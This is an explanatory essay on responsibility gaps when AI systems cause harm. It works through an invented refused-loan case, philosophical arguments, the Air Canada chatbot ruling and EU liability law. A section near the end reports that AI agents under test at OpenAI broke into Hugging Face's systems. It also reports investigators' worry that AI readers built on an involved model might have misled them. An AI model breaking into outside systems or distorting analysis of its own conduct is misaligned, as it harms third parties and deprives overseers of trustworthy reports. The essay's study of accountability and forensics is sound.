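Someone who has no control at the moment of harm may have had control earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he chose to drink, and people blame him for that choice. Philosophers call this tracing. By the same reasoning, managers who cannot control what a model does did control whether to use it, for which decisions, and with what checks.

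Matthias partly concedes the point in another footnote, where he writes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is central to the furniture maker's case because a warning or a check would have saved her order.

Coeckelbergh bases the objection on Aristotle, who held that people act responsibly only if they know what they are doing, and who listed the instrument they are using among the things they might be ignorant of. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system reached it is, in this sense, ignorant of her instrument. Coeckelbergh calls this at least a morally problematic overreliance, and possibly an attempt to offload responsibility. The judge could not then use the system's opacity as an excuse, because relying on an opaque system would be part of what she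 did wrong.

Using something that nobody can explain is not always wrong. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. It is wrong to use an opaque system without good evidence that it works, or without safeguards suited to its known weaknesses. Matthias could also reply that some tasks are too fast or too complicated for people, so society has no real alternative to using such systems. This is a serious argument for a cancer test in a village without a pathologist, but a poor excuse for a bank, whose staff assessed small firms before language models existed and could do so again.

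### Accepting responsibility in advance

Institutions can also agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a system does. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* discusses Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander accept liability in advance. The paper rejects their version but takes seriously the idea that people might take on responsibility simply by saying so, much as they can give permission by consenting.

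A company can take on some kinds of responsibility voluntarily. It can bind itself by a promise to pay for any harm its system does, or to investigate every complaint and report what it finds. It cannot take on blame this way, because an innocent person does not become guilty by volunteering to be blamed. If the furniture maker's bank had done everything that anyone could reasonably ask, a manager who said "blame me" would be generous, but blaming him would still be unfair.

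A promise made in advance to take responsibility for what a system does is most useful when no one can fairly be blamed for the harm it causes. But such a promise can be abused. A bank might name a junior employee as the "responsible person" for its model without giving her the power to change or stop it. A commitment is worth more from the institution that profits from the system and can afford to compensate people than from an individual employee.

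### Four gaps and the people who deny them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table lists them, with invented examples from the loan case.

| Gap | What goes missing | Part played by opacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom people can fairly blame | Makes it harder to predict and control what happens | The model fails in a way that nobody could have expected |
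| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | Hides the reasoning from those who rely on it | The officer cannot tell the applicant why he signed |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain themselves to citizens | Adds to secrecy and outsourcing | The supervisor uses a contractor's AI to choose which banks to inspect and cannot justify the choice |
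| Active responsibility | People who see and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Small | Managers never ask who would notice a misread figure |

They add that such gaps existed before AI. In a large bureaucracy, many people may each contribute a little to a bad result, so each has a fair excuse. AI adds more contributors, and machine learning adds a new source of excuses. In public agencies, AI also moves discretion from the official who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose work the public rarely sees.

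The gap in active responsibility matters most to the furniture maker because it came first. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says that discussion of AI has focused on who did something and who is liable for it, and to some extent on the duty to justify it. That leaves out the duty of care for a task. If one manager had been responsible for keeping misread figures out of letters, the harm might not have happened. Explaining the network better would have done little to create that duty.

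*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology has created a responsibility gap, so it rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the use of AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more moderate position, held by Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. On this view, the same could be true of AI, as long as society reduces the total risk, keeps each person's risk low, and sets the permitted failure rate as low as technology allows.

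Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people disagree about what it means for AI. This reply is strong for new kinds of failure but weaker for the misread sales figure, since any bookkeeper would recognise that reasonable care includes comparing a figure with the accounts.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. The idea is appealing when every option wrongs someone, as when a hospital has two patients and one bed, and a person who had to choose would carry the guilt for life. But a misread figure is not a tragic choice, because nobody gained by it and the bank could have avoided it in a minute.

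Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against expecting a single tool to close all four gaps. Explainable AI does not make managers care about misread figures, and a new liability rule does not help the loan officer explain a decision to the applicant. They favour designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. At the bank, this might mean giving the officer enough time, the right page of the accounts and the authority to overrule a draft.

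### Reasons the bank may not have

Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility involves both the person who acted, who may be blamed, and the person affected, who can reasonably ask "why?" and expect an answer. He therefore argues that AI should be explainable, both so that people who use it know what they are doing and so that they can give reasons to the people they use it on. One of his examples is a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing someone credit.

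In his view, the duty to explain belongs to people, not machines, and technical tools are useful to the extent that they help people do this. He asks for explanations that cover what those affected want and need to know, rather than complete transparency, and he suggests asking them what that is.

This makes the duty easier to meet, but the furniture maker's bank may still owe her a reason that no one has, including the bank itself. Starting from the same concern, *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that closing a responsibility gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for the decision, and that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.

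A loan officer who signs a model's draft refusal because the model is usually right has no reasons of his own, so he needs an explanation of the draft before he can tell the applicant what counted against her. But an officer who reads the accounts and works out for himself that the firm cannot afford the repayments can give her his own reasons for refusing the loan, even if he has no idea why the model agreed with him.

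He could try to answer with his reasons for using the system, such as "Our model makes fewer mistakes than our staff did, so we follow it." That may be true, and it is a kind of reason. Sometimes a reason for the procedure is all anyone can ask for. For example, if a school has more applicants than places and draws lots, a child who loses can fairly ask why the school used a lottery, but not what counted against her, because nothing did.

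A credit decision is different, since the bank implies that something about the firm justifies the refusal. The model's record justifies a policy towards all 20,000 applicants, including those it gets wrong, so the bank could cite that record to every one of them. Citing it in the furniture maker's letter would have been truthful, but it would have hidden the misread figure from her, and she could not have used it to show that the bank had made a mistake about her firm.

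Reasons for using a system can therefore replace reasons for a decision only when little is at stake and mistakes are easy to correct, as with a spam filter that keeps rejected emails in a folder. When more is at stake, a bank that has no reason to give for a decision can have a person decide the case again and explain the new decision. Coeckelbergh notes that some systems, such as those that trade shares or shoot down missiles, act too fast for this, so any answer comes too late. He thinks society should ask whether to automate such decisions to that degree.

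### A chatbot's promise

Responsibility can also be unclear when a system talks to customers. When people state or promise something, they commit themselves to the listener, who may then hold them to it. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, no one clearly takes on that commitment when a chatbot makes a statement or promise, and treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not solve the problem.

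A Canadian tribunal dealt with a practical version of this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

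Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

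The tribunal held Air Canada responsible without learning why its chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada supplied no information about what kind of system it was. The tribunal needed to know only that the company had put the chatbot in front of customers, that the answer was wrong, and that someone had lost money by believing it. The decision came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a letter from a bank. If the letter gives a false reason for a refusal, the bank has made a false statement, regardless of what software drafted it.

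### When the victim cannot prove what went wrong

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Other victims may have to show that something inside a product was faulty, which can be impossible if even its maker doesn't understand how it works. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, tries to address this problem. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

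Suppose the furniture maker's new saw uses AI to stop the blade when a hand comes near, but the saw fails and injures her. She has to prove that the saw was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. The directive helps her in several steps.

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
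2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the saw was defective.
3. If it does comply but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

According to the preamble, a claimant also does not have to explain how an AI system works, or why its workings make causation hard to prove, to show excessive difficulty. This shifts the consequences of not knowing how the system works from the injured person to the company that chose to sell an opaque product. This is fair because the company is better able to study the product, insure against accidents or use a simpler design.

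A manufacturer may still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a company can't rely on this defence just because it didn't understand its own system. If ordinary trials would have shown that the saw sometimes fails to detect a gloved hand, the company can't escape liability by arguing that nobody could interpret the network.

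None of this helps with the refused loan, because the lost order is a purely financial loss. The directive covers only injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some against deployers, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The furniture maker has to rely on national law and, if the bank processed data about her personally, on data protection law.

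### Who holds the evidence

If she does sue the bank, it has to account for the decision, but much of the evidence may be outside the bank. Piernot and Ana Jankov describe this as a split between legal duty and technical visibility in their November 2026 article, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* An AI-assisted decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often controlled by different companies. Piernot and Jankov argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

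Companies commonly record the inputs and outputs of an AI service. They often do not record the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and thresholds, or any later processing of the output. Without these records, it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

This could undermine even the bank's best explanation. If the model refused the loan in March, the provider updated it in June and the furniture maker complained in October, then the bank's forty runs tested the new version. They would show that the new version misreads the sales figure. The old version probably did too, but it might have refused her for some other reason. To be certain of the reason, the bank would need access to the March version and a record of everything the model received.

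The bank could have asked for both when it signed the contract. It controls its own prompts, retrieved documents and records of what the loan officer changed, so it has no excuse for losing those. The provider holds the old versions, its test results and, for a model on its own servers, the activations. A large bank can insist on access to old versions and notice of updates, but a small lender probably has to accept the provider's standard terms, and blaming it alone for lacking evidence it could not obtain would be unfair. A legal duty on providers to keep old versions available for a fixed period would help small deployers more than another duty to explain.

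### Explaining an incident afterwards

Even a provider with every record may struggle to explain what its system did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence they had.

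Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. This is an excellent record compared with what exists for most AI failures.

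The investigation also had weaknesses. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained some false entries, though those the investigators found were small and obvious.

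The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers had no access either. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not change one thing and run the model again, as the bank did for the furniture maker. How the behaviour had arisen in training was outside the scope of the investigation.

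Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He reports the same of OpenAI's own account. As far as the published reports show, the explanation rests on what the agents wrote and did, and nobody examined what the main model was computing. Henry, who works on methods for examining a model's computation, accepts that the tools for interpreting an episode like this are still at an early stage.

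Written reasoning is valuable evidence, but it can omit what influenced a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that actions are limited evidence too, because a harmful act does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have looked more closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. The post calls for a field of "model forensics" to distinguish knowing violations from innocent behaviour. METR had transcripts of the agents' stated reasons as well as their actions, but it could not check those reasons against the model.

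OpenAI built the model, ran the test and chose the safeguards, and the existing evidence is enough to hold it answerable for those choices without examining the model's activations. The missing explanation matters more for preventing the behaviour in future, because a company that does not know how training produced it cannot be sure that changing the training will stop it.

### Responsibility for the refused loan

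The model's misreading, the loan officer's signature and the lack of any check on reporting periods together caused the furniture maker's loss. Most of the blame belongs to the bank's managers. Even without knowing why the model confuses quarters with years, they could have discovered the problem with a modest test and caught this mistake with a check that takes a minute per application.

The officer shares the blame if he had the accounts and time to read them. If the bank gave him sixty files a day and expected him to sign, most of his share belongs to the people who set that workload. The provider is at fault if it found the problem in its own tests and didn't disclose it. If it did warn the bank, the managers have even less of an excuse. Nobody is to blame for the exact combination of parameters that turned 160,000 into an annual figure, because nobody chose it or could have recognised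 it in advance.

The bank is answerable to the furniture maker. It should tell her which figure was wrong, why nobody noticed, and what it is doing for the other firms. If it needs the provider's help to find out, it should get that help itself rather than leave it to her.

Compensation is less certain. Banks generally have no duty to lend, so she may struggle to recover the €30,000 even though the bank was careless. If she trades in her own name, she could argue that the bank broke data protection law by using inaccurate data about her, and claim for the resulting loss. The bank might then try to recover some of the money from the provider, if their contract allows it.

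If the bank had tested the model thoroughly and checked every figure, and the model had failed in a way nobody had seen before, there might be nobody to blame. But the bank would still have chosen to let a model it could not explain influence her application, so it would owe her a new decision from someone who could give reasons for it.
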